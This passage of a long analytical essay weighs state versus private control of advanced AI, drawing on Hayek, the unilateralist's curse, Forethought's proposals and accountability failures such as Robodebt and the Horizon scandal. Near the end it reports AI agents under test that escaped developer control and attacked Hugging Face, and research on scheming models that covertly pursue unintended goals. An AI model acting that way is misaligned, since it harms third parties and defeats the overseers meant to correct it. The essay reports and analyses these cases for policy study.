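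Hayek had in mind knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows which houses are about to come up for sale. A ministry cannot get this knowledge from statistics, because compiling them means lumping together things that differ in place and quality. Much of the knowledge is also out of date within days. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" has to make the decision.

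That person still needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and prices provide that information. Suppose a tin mine closes, or someone finds a new use for tin. The price rises, and a canning firm uses less tin without needing to know why. Thousands of other people also save tin, though nobody ordered them to. Makers of substitutes expand production, and the users of those substitutes adjust in turn.

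Two of Hayek's remarks limit how far his argument supports private AI companies. He called monopoly a halfway house between central planning and competition, so his argument also counts against a single dominant company. He also accepted that a body of well-chosen experts might be best placed to command scientific knowledge, although somebody would have to choose them. A few specialists can answer the scientific question of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, while the staff of a particular clinic know best whether it would save time there. Hayek's argument is therefore a strong reason to let many people decide how to use AI, but a weaker reason to let many laboratories decide which systems are safe to release.

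### Whether AI removes the obstacle

Socialists have hoped since the 1930s that better computers would make economic planning feasible, as Conversable Economist's *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible?* (2023) recounts. Modern AI has revived that hope, and some economists who are not socialists take the idea seriously. Acemoglu (2023) suggests that AI may have changed the terms of the debate even if Hayek was right about decentralisation.

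Brynjolfsson and Hitzig make the most careful case in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025). In their model, a head office works with two local managers, as in a chain of cafés. No contract can cover every useful effort, such as learning what a neighbourhood likes to eat, so people try harder when they own the premises and equipment they need to profit from that effort.

Two numbers decide who should own the cafés when local knowledge is no obstacle. The first, *λ*, is how many times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when head office directs both cafés together. The other, *α*, is the share of its value that this effort keeps if the manager works without head office. Central ownership is certain to produce more whenever

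*λ* > 1 + 3*α*.

For example, if effort keeps a fifth of its value without head office, then having a head office is better whenever coordination raises the value of effort by more than 60 per cent.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add Hayek's obstacle by supposing that only the manager can know the neighbourhood and that a café is worthless without that knowledge. If head office owns the ovens, the manager now has less reason to invest and head office has no more, so local ownership always produces more. AI undermines the assumption that only the manager can have this knowledge. It can turn paper records into data, use recordings of work to capture skills that workers could never put into words, find patterns that no person would notice, and process far more information than the staff of any head office. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig suggest that Walmart's systems, which draw on sales data from its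 tills, may now hold more information about surplus stock than a local shopkeeper has.

Their model predicts larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and they find the early evidence largely consistent with this. The same reasoning applies whether a ministry or a corporation runs the head office. If they are right, AI makes state planning more practical, but it also makes private ownership less likely to mean many decision-makers.

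On the other side, Martinelli (2024) argues in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning* that planning eliminates entrepreneurs and that no AI can replace them. Entrepreneurs bet on things nobody has tried, while data record only what people have already done. For example, perfect sales records in 2006 would have told a planner little about how many people would pay for a phone without a keypad. *The Algorithmic Calculation Problem* also rejects the claim that AI has made Hayek obsolete, arguing that the claim rests on a misinterpretation of language models' abilities.

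Martinelli's argument is less convincing against an AI that can invent products and test them. A planner could give thousands of AI managers a budget each and let them choose their own projects. But someone would still have to decide which projects had succeeded. If customers and investors decide by spending their own money, the planner has recreated a market, and if the planner decides, Hayek's problem returns. Companies and households would also be using AI, so the planner would have more activity to follow. AI probably increases what one office can run well, such as a power grid or a chain of shops, but that doesn't justify running everything from one office.

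### Thierer and Ball against central direction

Adam Thierer applies a similar argument to the AI industry itself. In the June 2026 essay for the R Street Institute, he calls markets a process of discovery, in which firms try different ideas and customers reveal which ones work. Under government ownership, officials would have to choose which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop. Thierer objects to part-ownership for the same reason, and thinks broad taxes and general regulation could deal with the worries about AI. He also sees the record of government control over communications technology as a warning for both free speech and innovation.

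The history of neural networks partly supports his view. For long periods most AI researchers thought them a dead end, and a single authority over AI research in the 1990s might well have stopped funding them. Geoffrey Hinton and a few others kept working on them, supported from 2004 by the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which is partly publicly funded. The idea survived because researchers could turn to several funders, some of them public.

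A single project can also try more than one approach. During the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, General Leslie Groves paid for several methods of producing bomb material at once because nobody knew which would work. But this depended on the judgement of the people in charge. In a competitive industry, an approach can survive even if the head of the largest firm dislikes it.

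The Manhattan Project became a popular model for AI in 2024. In "IV. The Project", part of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the government would step in once most experts believed superintelligence was close, much as it had with the bomb. That November, a US commission on relations with China asked Congress for a similar programme to build AGI. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) thought the Manhattan Project model too narrow and preferred the Apollo programme because it drew on the whole of society.

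Dean Ball, who later advised the White House on AI, also wrote about an AGI Manhattan Project in 2024. As PJ Media's *Who Should Control AI's Most Disruptive Tools?* recounts, he criticised the idea of giving the government "command-and-control powers" over AI development, or the power to direct what laboratories build. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Ball called AI-assisted bioweapons a real threat and said he thought some form of superintelligence was very likely within 20 years. He also worried about the power of AI companies worth $50 trillion. But he thinks a democratic government is meant to react to what its people want rather than move ahead of them. Ball has since joined OpenAI to build a policy team, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, which gives him a stake in the question that he did not have in 2024.

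A government that only reacts to mistakes does badly when the first one is permanent. The entrepreneur Charles Jennings, whom PJ Media contrasts with Ball, wants every frontier model to go through a national laboratory that can reject it, because he thinks a company that depends on profit should not make the final decision. He compares AI with nuclear weapons, but Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that this comparison is leading AI policy astray. One difference is that the bomb had a single customer, while almost every industry can use AI.

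### The unilateralist's curse

Hayek and Thierer stress what many decision-makers can discover. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a danger of having many. Suppose several people can each take a step that affects everyone, and all of them want only the common good. If each acts on their own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is best, because the person who acts tends to be the one who has most overestimated the benefits. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this to auctions, where the winner has often paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less.

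Suppose five developers can each release a dangerous system. Each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe, and their mistakes are independent. All five hold back with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent, so the chance that at least one releases it is about 23 per cent. An equally careful single authority would release it 5 per cent of the time.

For a useful system, though, many decision-makers are better than one. A single authority might have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly blocking it. If five developers each have the same chance and decide independently, the public goes without the system only if all five block it, which has a probability of 0.05⁵, or about one in three million.

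Which arrangement is better depends on how much harm a dangerous release would do. Suppose 10 out of every 100 systems are dangerous. On average, the single authority releases 0.5 dangerous systems and blocks 4.5 useful ones, while the five developers release about 2.3 dangerous systems and block almost no useful ones. The authority is therefore better if one dangerous release does more harm than about 2.6 useful systems do good. A system that could help someone start a pandemic would easily meet that test, but an unreliable spreadsheet assistant would not.

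The number of developers matters less the more errors they share. Real developers share many errors because they hire from the same universities, train on similar data and may rely on the same outside tests. Suppose a flaw in a shared test misleads all five developers 3 per cent of the time, and each developer's own mistakes bring its total error rate to 5 per cent, as before. The chance that at least one releases a dangerous system falls from 23 to 13 per cent, while the chance that all five block a useful one rises from almost nothing to 3 per cent. If the developers shared every error, they would behave like a single authority and both figures would be 5 per cent.

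Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which discourages people from acting alone against the judgement of the group. The five developers could apply it by taking a majority vote. A regulator with a veto could also restrain a mistaken developer. The table compares these rules, and its last two columns cover the case where the flawed test misleads the regulator too.

| Who decides | Dangerous system released (independent errors) | Useful system blocked (independent errors) | Dangerous system released (partly shared errors) | Useful system blocked (partly shared errors) |
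|---|---|---|---|---|
| One authority | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Five developers, each alone | 23% | almost 0% | 13% | 3% |
| Five developers, by majority vote | 0.1% | 0.1% | 3% | 3% |
| Five developers, with a regulator's veto | 1% | 5% | 3% | 5% |

The majority vote does best because three developers have to make the same mistake before it does any harm. The regulator's veto also beats the single authority, since it lets through fewer dangerous systems and blocks no more useful ones. This favours regulated companies over a state project that judges its own work. But neither rule can reduce the risk below 3 per cent when a flawed test misleads everyone, so it is worth paying for tests that do not share the same flaws.

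Nuclear physicists faced the unilateralist's curse in 1939. Leo Szilard feared a German atomic bomb and asked colleagues in the United States and France not to publish evidence that a chain reaction in uranium was possible. Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its results in April. Within days two scientists in Hamburg wrote to the German military about nuclear explosives. In 1940 Szilard persuaded Fermi to keep his measurements on graphite secret. German researchers never saw the measurements and designed their reactors to use heavy water, which was much harder to obtain than graphite.

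A rule against acting alone also has drawbacks. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that independent action usually benefits society. Many scientists and whistleblowers who turned out to be right would have stayed silent if they had deferred to their colleagues. This case for acting alone is strongest when others can correct a mistake afterwards. It is weaker when a developer puts a model's weights online, because nobody can recall the copies.

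### One Western project or several

The most direct way to reduce the number of frontier developers is to merge them. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines what a merger would change.

It is unclear how a merger of Western AI developers would affect racing. It would end most of the competition between them, but also remove any pressure to outdo each other on safety. Pooling their chips might widen the American lead over China and leave more time to pause before the most dangerous stage. But China might respond with a merger of its own, and bureaucracy might slow the American project. A government that had justified the project as a way to beat China would also find it hard to stop.

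The effect of a single project on power is clearer. No rival would have both the expertise and the motive to expose the project's faults. The rest of the world would probably get less access to advanced AI, because a monopoly, unlike a company with competitors, doesn't have to sell its best products. The project would also work more closely with the White House than any one of several companies could, because a president's attention is limited. Forethought thinks these changes would make a coup easier.

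Careful design could soften these effects. The project could train and test the models and let many companies adapt and sell them. The law could forbid the project to lobby politicians or invest in the media. Forethought doubts that such limits would last. Competing companies must sell their products to survive, while a monopoly would sell its products only as a matter of policy, which whoever runs it could change.

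Forethought concludes that merging the Western projects would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but stresses that this is very uncertain. It also expects the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement to matter more than the number of projects.

Forethought argues that if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both make a profit. The rising cost of training therefore wouldn't necessarily leave only one developer, despite what some people believe. Competition law also restricts monopolies. One developer could still gain a runaway lead if AI speeds up AI research, but governments could require it to sell access to models nearly as good as its best, or to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best.

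### Security against theft

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the result of an enormous investment for free. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) describes many routes for theft, including data centres, imported hardware, disloyal staff and side channels, which are unintended signals such as a chip's power use. Private companies may be unable to close them all. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that stopping theft by a determined state may be impossible without government help.

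A single project would have fewer security systems to defend, more money to defend them with, and probably the best protection the government has. If five laboratories each had a 10 per cent chance of having their model weights stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be 41 per cent, assuming the risks were independent, compared with 10 per cent for a single laboratory with the same protection. But if government help cut the risk at each of the five to 2 per cent, their combined risk would also be just under 10 per cent. The security argument for merging is therefore strong only if the government can't or won't protect several laboratories at once. Forethought, which claims no expertise on this point, sees no reason in principle why the government couldn't.

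A single project would also be a more valuable target and might provoke stronger attacks earlier. Forethought therefore expects a merger to improve security more against criminals and weaker states than against China, which has the skill to attack and would have an even stronger motive to do so. The Manhattan Project was a single secret programme, and its security failed. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at its Los Alamos laboratory, gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb, in 1949, was a close copy.

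### A government-led project with several countries

Forethought's later *AGI and World Government* (2026) makes a different kind of argument. It considers an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI so quickly that the first project to reach AGI soon has superintelligence and can dominate every other country. The project's leaders would then become something like a world government.

In that scenario, Forethought prefers governments to companies. Boards and shareholders have no experience of holding political power, and even if they kept control of the chief executive, a company's largest shareholders represent only a small part of society. Democratic government is the best way yet tried of controlling political power. Forethought also expects a government to seize any company that came close to dominance. A private project would then come under state control anyway, after a hurried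 takeover and without other countries' involvement.

Forethought wants several democracies to share the project, so that if one turned authoritarian the others could oppose it. It cites a survey of 24 countries, in which 64 per cent of respondents thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join, the figure was 31 per cent. This supports a coalition of democracies over a worldwide vote, though 31 per cent is still high.

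Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* describes in detail a project modeled on Intelsat, which governments set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites, at first under a temporary agreement. Nine countries would found it: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI. Anyone else would need approval to train a model using more than 10²⁷ calculations, so the project could slow down without losing its lead.

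The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to settle ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. The United States could therefore block any major decision, but would need five other founders to pass one. This resembles the majority vote in the table, except that one voter can block any decision.

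Half the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The switches guard against a country trying to take over the project, but one of the nine founders could also use them by mistake. If any founder could use the switches alone, and each had a 5 per cent chance of doing so wrongly in a crisis, the chance of a wrongful shutdown would be 37 per cent. Forethought mentions a milder version, in which each country can destroy only its own share of the chips.

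The founders would also divide the encrypted weights among themselves, perhaps with Shamir's secret sharing. Suppose a secret number unlocks the weights, and the founders want any six of the nine to be able to recover it. They choose a random curve that can be worked out from any six of its points and whose value at zero is the secret number. Each founder receives a different point on the curve, other than the one at zero. Six founders can reconstruct the curve and read off the secret, but five learn nothing about it. The method protects stored copies best, because a computer has to decrypt the weights before it can run the model.

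Hastings-Woodhouse proposes safeguards for a purely American project but does not say whether the United States should have one. Several are meant to recreate the second opinions that a merger would remove. Technical staff would have to report dangerous abilities to the project's leaders at set intervals, after each large increase in computing power, and whenever a listed ability appeared. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a channel like CRITIC, the American system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour.

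Staff could also raise objections through a representative who kept their names secret, and the project would have to resolve them. A board of technical experts would have the legal power to approve or refuse the training of new models. One team would estimate the risk of catastrophe, and a separate team would manage it. These rules would make honest mistakes less likely, but if the project belongs to one government, they depend on that government's willingness to obey them. The international design gives foreign governments the power to refuse, and an American president can't dismiss them.

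### Which assumptions matter

The two positions are compatible because they answer different questions. The 2024 analysis is about whether to merge several Western projects into one. *AGI and World Government* considers who should run the first project to reach AGI if that project will dominate the world, and states that it is not an overall recommendation. A large intelligence explosion would favour the international project, because the company that reached AGI first would have no serious rival to restrain it. Slower progress would give competitors time to catch up and regulators time to act, which would strengthen the case for keeping several companies.

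The choice also depends on how large each danger is. Forethought's 2024 analysis put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, and noted that many people's estimates are higher. Someone who puts it at 50 per cent might accept a large risk of dictatorship to have fewer developers and more time for safety work, but only if a single project would go more slowly. It would not if China sped up in response. Merging companies into one project also gains little if governments can regulate and protect several of them well.

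Forethought's views on the international project have already shifted with these assumptions. In a note to the design, its author reports becoming more hesitant about the project because they now expect a milder intelligence explosion and think companies are more likely to make AI safe for ordinary commercial reasons.

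## Who can stop, sue or replace the people in charge

Votes and vetoes prevent some bad decisions about AI, but not all. When a bad decision causes harm, someone has to notice the harm, stop it, compensate the victims and perhaps remove whoever was responsible. The people who can do these things are mostly different for governments and companies.

### The means of correction

| Holder | Who or what corrects it | How fast it works | What disables it |
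|---|---|---|---|
| State | Elections | Every two to five years | Few or unpopular victims; secrecy; one vote has to cover every issue |
| State | Courts | Days for an urgent order, years for a full case | Sovereign immunity; classified evidence; cost |
| State | Legislature | Weeks for a hearing, a year or more for an inquiry or a law | A majority loyal to the government; withheld documents |
| State | Auditors, ombudsmen and freedom-of-information law | Weeks for a request, months for an audit | Classification; blacked-out pages; findings that bind nobody |
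| Company | Customers | Minutes to months | Lack of rivals; harm to people who are not customers |
| Company | Board | Hours to days | Founder voting control; staff and investors who side with the chief executive |
| Company | Shareholders | Minutes to sell, up to a year to vote | Founder voting control; profit from the harm |
| Company | Employees | Days | Non-disclosure terms; fear of losing shares |
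| Company | Liability suits | Years | Harm that is hard to trace; too few assets; legal shields |
| Company | Regulators | Days for an emergency order, years for new rules | No legal mandate; no access to information; capture by the industry |

Under sovereign immunity, people may sue or prosecute a state only where the state allows it. Founders who have voting control of a company usually get it from a special class of shares with extra votes. Mark Zuckerberg owns roughly an eighth of Meta but casts about three-fifths of the votes, so the other shareholders cannot remove him even if they all agree.

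Companies seem easier to correct quickly than governments. A board can dismiss a chief executive in an afternoon, while voters may have to wait four years to replace a government. Legislatures and courts also have power over companies, so a company answers to more institutions than a government does. But nearly all of them need to know what has happened before they can act, and both companies and governments can hide it. Three scandals over government software show how long it can take for the facts to come out, even in democracies with a free press.

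### Robodebt

In 2015 Australian officials began testing a cheaper way to find people who had been overpaid welfare, and from 2016 they ran it largely without human checks. The scheme, which became known as Robodebt, compared each person's yearly income in tax records with the fortnightly earnings they had reported. Where the department had no evidence of what a person earned each fortnight, it divided the yearly income by 26.

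Suppose someone earned A$26,000 between July and December, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the tax year, correctly reporting no earnings. Averaging spread their wages over the whole year at A$1,000 a fortnight, so they seemed to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. The department demanded money and left the recipient to prove the demand was wrong, often with payslips from years earlier.

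The government wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from roughly 433,000 people and collected about A$750 million of it. Two mothers later gave evidence about sons who had killed themselves after the department pursued them for debts.

Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging would be unlawful unless parliament changed the law. Victims and journalists publicised the errors from late 2016. The ombudsman investigated in 2017, but officials misled the investigators, and the report did not find the scheme unlawful. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt. An appeal would have brought the question into open court, but the government did not appeal and continued the scheme. The tribunal did not publish rulings of this kind, so other victims could not use Carney's.

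Lawyers at Victoria Legal Aid finally forced the government to back down by taking it to court. When Madeleine Masterton sued in February 2019, the department wiped out her debt, so the court no longer had a reason to rule on it. The lawyers then brought a second case for Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had seized. In November 2019, more than four years after the first trials, the government conceded that her debt had no legal basis and stopped relying on averaging alone.

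By the May 2019 election, Robodebt had been in the news for over two years, but its victims made up less than 3 per cent of the electorate, and the governing coalition won again. Labor then promised a royal commission and set one up after winning the 2022 election. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". No minister had to pay anything. Taxpayers paid for the refunds, A$112 million in compensation and a further A$475 million that the government agreed to in 2025. The public service commissioner found that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct.

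### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority harmed fewer people, but harmed many of them far more severely. The authority also pays childcare benefit, and from the mid-2000s its officials treated small errors as a reason to take back the whole sum. A parent who had received €12,000 and could not document a €200 contribution of their own might have to repay all €12,000. Officials did not let parents they had labelled as fraudsters repay in instalments. From 2013 a risk-scoring model that learned from past cases helped to choose which applications to check, and one factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International found that staff who handled high-risk files received no explanation of the score.

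By 2025 the state had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Many had fallen deep into debt, and some had lost their homes.

The courts made matters worse for years, because the Council of State, the highest administrative court, accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote that it had acted wrongly and should compensate parents, but her superiors did not follow her advice. When parents asked for their files, officials sent some parents pages that were almost entirely blacked out. The people who did most to expose the wrongdoing were Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for some of the families, journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws, and two members of parliament, Renske Leijten and Pieter Omtzigt, the latter from a governing party.

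A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020, and the whole cabinet resigned the next month. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party then won the most seats in the March election, and he stayed in office. Prosecutors declined to charge the tax authority, partly because Dutch law gives the state immunity for such acts. The privacy regulator fined it €2.75 million, but this only moved taxpayers' money between public accounts. Compensation has cost taxpayers billions more.

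Both governments eventually admitted fault and paid the victims, which is more than most victims of an authoritarian state could expect. But correction depended on outsiders whom ministers could not dismiss, and it came only after years of harm. More advanced AI could make such cases harder to expose. Simple arithmetic could show that income averaging produced false debts, but Dutch parents with high risk scores had no way to check how those scores were calculated. Other failures may never have come to light, so these two cases may understate how slowly governments correct themselves.

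### Responsibility lost between the Post Office and Fujitsu

Governments often buy software instead of writing it, so the government and the supplier can blame each other. The British Post Office, a state-owned company, began installing an accounting system called Horizon in 1999. The supplier was ICL, later part of the Japanese firm Fujitsu. Horizon was ordinary software, not AI, and some of its faults made money appear to be missing from branch accounts.

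The Post Office blamed the shortfalls on the subpostmasters who ran the branches. Their contracts made them responsible for the missing money, so many paid from their savings. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, false accounting and similar crimes in cases that relied on Horizon. The Post Office brought about 700 of the prosecutions itself, which English law allows companies to do. A public inquiry concluded in 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

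Each institution relied on another. The Post Office told courts that Horizon was reliable and used Fujitsu staff as witnesses. Fujitsu knew of faults in Horizon, and its engineers could alter branch accounts remotely, but it did not decide whom to prosecute. Ministers left the matter to the Post Office's managers. English courts presumed that a computer worked properly unless they were given reason to doubt it, and a subpostmaster without access to Fujitsu's records could seldom give them one.

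Competition did not protect the subpostmasters either. Fujitsu's customer was the Post Office, which was content with the system, and the subpostmasters could not choose another. Similarly, if an AI company sold a model to a police force, the people the police investigated could not choose a different one.

*Computer Weekly* first reported the complaints in 2009. Alan Bates, a former subpostmaster, organised the victims, and 555 of them sued. In December 2019 the Post Office settled for £57.75 million, most of which went to legal costs and the firms that financed the case. The judge found that Horizon had been unreliable and compared the Post Office's denials to "maintaining that the earth is flat". But Parliament did not clear most of the remaining victims until May 2024, a few months after a television drama made the case famous. By mid-2025 taxpayers had paid over £1 billion in redress.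 Fujitsu had acknowledged a moral duty to contribute but had not yet paid.

A government that buys AI could avoid some of this by settling in advance who must compensate victims first, and by letting anyone it accuses see the supplier's logs.

### The removal of Sam Altman

OpenAI built an unusual safeguard into its structure. A non-profit controlled the company, and its directors had a duty to put the non-profit's mission, that AGI should benefit all of humanity, ahead of any obligation to investors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion without getting a seat on the board.

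On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave no examples. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many of them expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the dismissal had put that deal in doubt. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors, also signed the letter. Five days after the dismissal, Altman was chief executive again, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him had lost their seats.

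People still disagree about whether the board was right. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had withheld information for years and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. The law firm WilmerHale investigated for the new board and concluded in 2024 that a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety, had caused the dismissal, and that Altman's conduct had not required it. On that view, staff and investors corrected a mistake by the board. But the staff's ability to leave protected Altman, and staff and investors would have had the same money at stake even if the directors had been right about a serious danger.

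Criticism from former employees turned out to be another weak safeguard. The journalist Kelsey Piper reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had made departing staff sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman apologised, and OpenAI released former employees from the promise.

In late 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended its non-profit's control of the company. Former employees and others objected, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities there, had the power to challenge it. OpenAI gave up that part of the plan in May 2025. The revised structure took effect in October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds about 26 per cent of the for-profit OpenAI Group, and Microsoft holds about 27 per cent. The foundation appoints and can dismiss the company's directors,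 who must consider only the mission when deciding safety and security matters. A foundation committee can also halt a release.

The OpenAI foundation has strong formal powers over the company but may hesitate to use them. Its stake was worth about $130 billion in 2025, so a decision that hurt the company would also reduce the foundation's assets. The foundation and the company also had largely the same directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had no financial stake in OpenAI, and they won more concessions from it in 2025 than its own directors had in 2023.

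### The states' lawsuits

Attorneys general can also sue where individual victims would struggle to win. A family suing over a death has to show that a chatbot's answers caused it. Under consumer law, a state can often win by proving that the company misled the public about safety, even if the state cannot trace any particular injury to the chatbot.

Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026, bringing ten counts and seeking to hold Altman personally liable (Tech Times, *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front*, 2026). The case spent part of the summer in federal court before a judge returned it to state court (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026). On 28 September, Florida asked for an order that would bar OpenAI from developing models without guardrails from a third party and from offering ChatGPT to minors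 (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). The attorney general argues that OpenAI cannot properly regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, 2026).

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) identifies the main charge as false claims of safety, especially to parents. The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent, and Iowa adds a count about the company's testing of autonomous agents. OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for children and wanted industry-wide policies (WDBO, *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children*, 2026). Texas brought a similar case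 on 23 October (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

California's suit of 16 November is different because it concerns people who may never have used an OpenAI product. It follows a July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about them. He relies on the state's law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, an old legal claim against anyone who interferes with rights the whole community shares.

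Much of the dispute is about information. Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to his investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) highlights Bonta's accusation that the company answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted letters. If the accusation is true, even a large state with the legal power to demand evidence, which customers and journalists lack, struggled to learn what had happened inside a private company.

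California is asking a court to order changes and to make the two defendants, the foundation and the company, give up profits from the alleged violations and each pay a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalty would be at most $400,000. It could be far larger if the court counted misleading statements instead. In 2020 a California judge counted the misleading leaflets and brochures that Johnson & Johnson had issued about its pelvic implants and ordered it to pay $344 million, which an appeal court later cut to $302 million. A binding order about how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to it than the money.

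None of these cases appears to have reached judgment by early December 2026. In the week after filing, Bonta explained his suit publicly, writing that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety" (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The states' litigation against Meta suggests that the remaining cases may take years. Dozens of states sued Meta over harm to children in October 2023, and it agreed to an $18 billion settlement and new safety measures in August 2026. AI companies can release several generations of models in that time.

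Law can also protect companies from such suits. Olivier Sylvain, a law professor and former adviser at the US Federal Trade Commission, blames this protection on Section 230, a 1996 statute that shields websites from liability for what their users post, and on courts that interpreted it too broadly. How far the statute covers a chatbot's own words is unsettled. In *I've been studying Big Tech for a long time* (Sylvain, 2026), he admires Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon some military uses of its models, but thinks voters should set such limits in a democracy, because a company may change its mind when money is at stake. A rival may also take the work, as OpenAI did within hours of the government's move against Anthropic, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). Robodebt is a reason to doubt voters would set good limits quickly, but a law would at least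 bind every company.

### Models that never reach a customer

Customers can discipline a company only through the products it sells. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Stix, Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, define "internal deployment" as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect developers to use the most capable systems internally first, and some may never be released.

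An AI company that once needed customers for revenue might sell less and keep its best systems for itself, partly for commercial reasons. A frontier model may be worth more to its developer for AI research than as a product, and selling it would help competitors and show them how far ahead the company was. The company could do this only if investors were willing to pay for the computing power.

This removes several rows of the table. Customers cannot cancel, outside researchers cannot find faults, and a law that covers only products offered to the public may never apply. The directors and employees remain as checks, along with any regulator that has the right to inspect the company.

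Stix and colleagues fear two outcomes. A company might use a "scheming" AI, which covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, to help build later models, and so spread the problem to them before anyone detects it. Or an intelligence explosion inside one company might give its leaders enormous power without the public or the government noticing. Both would be just as possible in a state laboratory, and Stix and colleagues note that most of their concerns would still apply if companies merged with a government project. Classification would make such a project harder for outsiders to scrutinize, although legislators with security clearance might be able to do so.

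Laws can cover AI that a company uses only internally. Stix and colleagues reviewed over 20 passed or proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union, and found that in most of them courts could read "deploy" to include use inside a company. Regulators in other industries already control some internal activities, such as who may handle dangerous toxins in a laboratory. For AI, Stix and colleagues recommend that companies test models for scheming before using them internally, limit which staff may use them, set up an internal oversight board, and report to selected government agencies. These are recommendations to companies, so a company that wanted secrecy could ignore them. A 2025 California law goes further by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, though the developers write the assessments themselves.

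By 2026 internal deployment had become ordinary. In August, Anthropic said it had no plans to release "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding and generating data (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). The company called it one of many exploratory versions that it trains but does not intend to sell.

The gap between public and private models had grown by November. More than two dozen sources told Mills (2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*) that Anthropic and OpenAI both held models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. Staff also debated whether to reserve future frontier models for internal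 use.

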